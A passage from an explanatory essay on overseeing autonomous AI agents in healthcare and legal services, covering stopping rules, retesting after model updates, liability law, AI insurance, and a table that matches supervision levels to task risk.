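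A rule can also stop a service too readily. Suppose a health system accepts one serious harm per 5,000 renewals, and its agent handles 5,000 a month. If a single harm stops the service, an agent that causes harm at exactly the accepted rate will be stopped in 63% of months. If the rule requires three harms in a month, that agent will be stopped in only 8% of months, and one that causes harm five times as often will be stopped in 88%. But waiting for a third harm before acting is hard to justify to the patients harmed in the meantime. A sensible compromise is to have doctors approve renewals of the drug involved after the first harm, and all renewals after the third.

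Either response requires doctors available to take over. At five minutes each, 5,000 renewals a month take 417 hours, the work of two or three full-time doctors. A clinic that has dismissed its doctors to save money will be reluctant to use its own stopping rule.

### Testing again after an update

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) shows what it takes to test every new version of an agent. The agent, Hyperscribe, turns recordings of medical visits into entries in the patient's record. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and employs several of the paper's authors, had 20 clinicians spend 919 hours writing marking criteria for 823 cases. After that, testing a new version cost about $3,600 in computing.

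The first four versions, which differed mainly in their instructions and structure, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used newer language models, and its median score rose to 95%. Changing the underlying model can therefore alter an agent far more than months of work on its instructions, and a change for the worse could be just as large.

During the Boston study, AMIE's developers also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients, because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, and a doctor was watching every conversation. Without that doctor, a larger loss could have affected patients before anyone noticed it.

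Retesting costs $3,600 a version, which a company can hardly call too expensive. Writing criteria for decisions is harder. Hyperscribe only documents what happened in a visit, yet its clinicians found it difficult to turn treatment plans into criteria. Retesting on the same cases also becomes less informative as developers adjust the agent to them, so some cases should be new each time.

### Negligence and product liability

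Suppose an agent renews lisinopril for a patient who also takes spironolactone, and she is taken to hospital with dangerously high potassium. If a doctor had approved the renewal, she could sue the doctor for negligence. If no doctor was involved in the decision, she can still argue that the company that runs the agent was negligent in how it designed, tested or monitored the service, for example by letting the agent renew lisinopril without recent blood results.

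She may lose if the company took every reasonable precaution and the agent still made a mistake. A court could avoid that result by judging the agent's decision by the standard of a reasonable doctor, however careful the company was. Michelle Mello told the radio programme Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will be responsible as a prescribing doctor is, because courts have rarely had to decide the question (Stanford Law School summarises the interview).

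The patient could also sue under product liability law. She would have to show that a defect in the agent harmed her, but often would not have to show that anyone was careless. She could argue that a safer design was available, such as one that checked laboratory results, or that the company failed to warn her of the risk. In the US, makers of prescription drugs can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, but that defence makes little sense when there is no doctor.

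US courts disagree about when software counts as a product. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which gives companies a reason to keep good logs.

Product liability is much less useful to the plumber. It mainly covers injury and property damage, and the EU directive excludes purely financial losses. If an agent misses the deadline for his £3,000 claim, he has to rely on his contract with the firm or sue it for negligence. A client of a regulated law firm is therefore in a much stronger position than someone who gets the same bad advice from a chatbot.

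### Who accepts the risk

The maker of LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye test, accepts liability in place of the clinicians who use it. This is fair, because nobody at the clinic reads the photographs, and it gives the maker a financial reason to keep the test accurate. However, accepting liability is easier for a test that covers a single eye disease than for a general agent.

Doctronic's position is less clear. The company's malpractice policy covers its AI, according to Fortune (2026), but a liability policy normally pays only when the company is legally responsible. Doctronic's terms of service include a disclaimer of a kind that Utah now says its agreements forbid. If a court upheld such a disclaimer, the patient could get nothing from the company or its insurer. Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that Utah's agreements don't protect a company from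 all liability and can require it to compensate users.

### Insurance for AI care and AI legal work

Several insurers now sell cover for AI errors. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy at Lloyd's of London that covers hallucinations and declining performance, according to Pearl Health's *The Missing Market*. Corgi began selling cover for AI systems in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company plans to combine insurance with audits and certification of agents, according to Fortune (2025). In medicine, some malpractice insurers have added special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, an executive at The Doctors Company told Medical Economics in 2025.

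Most law firms' liability policies do not expressly exclude AI, according to IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. But the insurance broker Gallagher warns that cover for AI errors may depend on adequate supervision. A firm that moves from approving every document to checking a sample could therefore lose its cover while taking on more risk, so it should get the insurer's written agreement first.

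Insurers may also become stricter. In one survey, seven of 13 insurers of American lawyers reported a rise in AI-related claims over the past year (Bolivar, *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*). Sources told Insurance Insider US that law firms could be among the first professionals to face new exclusions. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers may leave some losses uncovered as they narrow each type of policy separately.

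An injured patient could easily fall into such a gap. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes a lawyer who is unsure whether a physical injury caused by AI belongs under general liability or cyber insurance. EPIC Insurance Brokers (2026) describes a similar problem in hospitals, where one insurer can call an error a technology failure and another can call it medical care.

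An agent that repeats one mistake can also exhaust an insurance policy. If a faulty rule injures 200 patients who are each owed $100,000, the total is $20 million. A policy that pays up to $5 million a year would cover a quarter of that, and a small company might be unable to pay the rest.

Insurance helps reduce errors if insurers inspect an agent before covering it and charge more for a bad record. They have few past claims to base prices on, though, so a low premium is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Insurance also does not satisfy a professional's other duties. One suggestion, associated with the AI-based law firm Crosby, is that insurance could replace a lawyer's supervision. The Law Gazette's *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance* objects that unsupervised output would not meet the professional rules for legal advice. Jake Sendar, who founded a rival AI system, said that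 a firm working without that supervision would be selling software with insurance.

### Should the maker or the deploying firm pay?

The case for requiring the maker to pay for an agent's errors is that the maker can do the most to prevent them. It designs and tests the agent, sees the mistakes the agent makes for all its customers, and can correct them everywhere at once. A small clinic can't inspect a language model, so it has little choice but to trust the company that sells it.

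But the clinic or law firm that deploys an agent chooses its tasks, connects it to patients' or clients' records, sets the threshold for escalation and provides the people who handle referrals. If a clinic saves money by not connecting the agent to its laboratory, the maker should not have to pay for any harm that results. If makers always paid, clinics would also have less reason to watch for errors.

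"The maker" may also be two companies, if the agent runs on a language model rented from another company. That company may not know that anyone is using its model to prescribe.

The best arrangement is probably for the patient or client to claim compensation from the firm that provided the service, and for that firm to recover the money from the software's maker if the product was at fault. The injured person then has one obvious party to sue and doesn't have to work out which software failed. However, large AI companies can write contracts that refuse to reimburse a small clinic or law firm. A regulator could prevent this by requiring makers to accept liability for faults in their products before anyone uses them without approval of each decision. Doctronic and Garfield both built the services they run, so their patients and clients already have one company to claim from.

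### Matching the arrangement to the task

How much supervision a task needs depends on three things. If a mistake is easy to undo, a professional can review the decision after it takes effect. If a mistake would do severe harm, even a small chance of it may be unacceptable. If mistakes are discovered quickly, incident reports and stopping rules can limit the number of people affected. The table gives the least supervision each kind of task could safely have, assuming the agent has already passed the tests for that task and works within enforced limits.

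| If the agent makes a mistake | Medical example | Legal example | Least supervision | Arrangements it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, mild, noticed quickly | Cream for mild acne | First reminder about an unpaid invoice | Sampled review | Escalation, and an easy way to complain |
| Easy to undo, moderate, noticed slowly | Choosing which patients are due a routine check | Sorting documents for disclosure | Sampled review that includes what the agent left out | Random and targeted samples |
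| Possible to repair, serious, noticed in days or weeks | Renewing lisinopril with recent blood results | Issuing a small claim the debtor has not disputed | Review soon after effect | Escalation, a checker with independent records, and a stopping rule |
| Hard to undo, serious, noticed late | Starting a blood thinner | Advising a client to settle or not to sue | Approval before effect, which can be delayed sign-off | A full record, and a way for the professional to question the patient or client |
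| Impossible to undo, severe, no time to wait | Possible heart attack | A disputed claim whose time limit expires today | The professional decides with AI advice | Immediate escalation to someone on duty |
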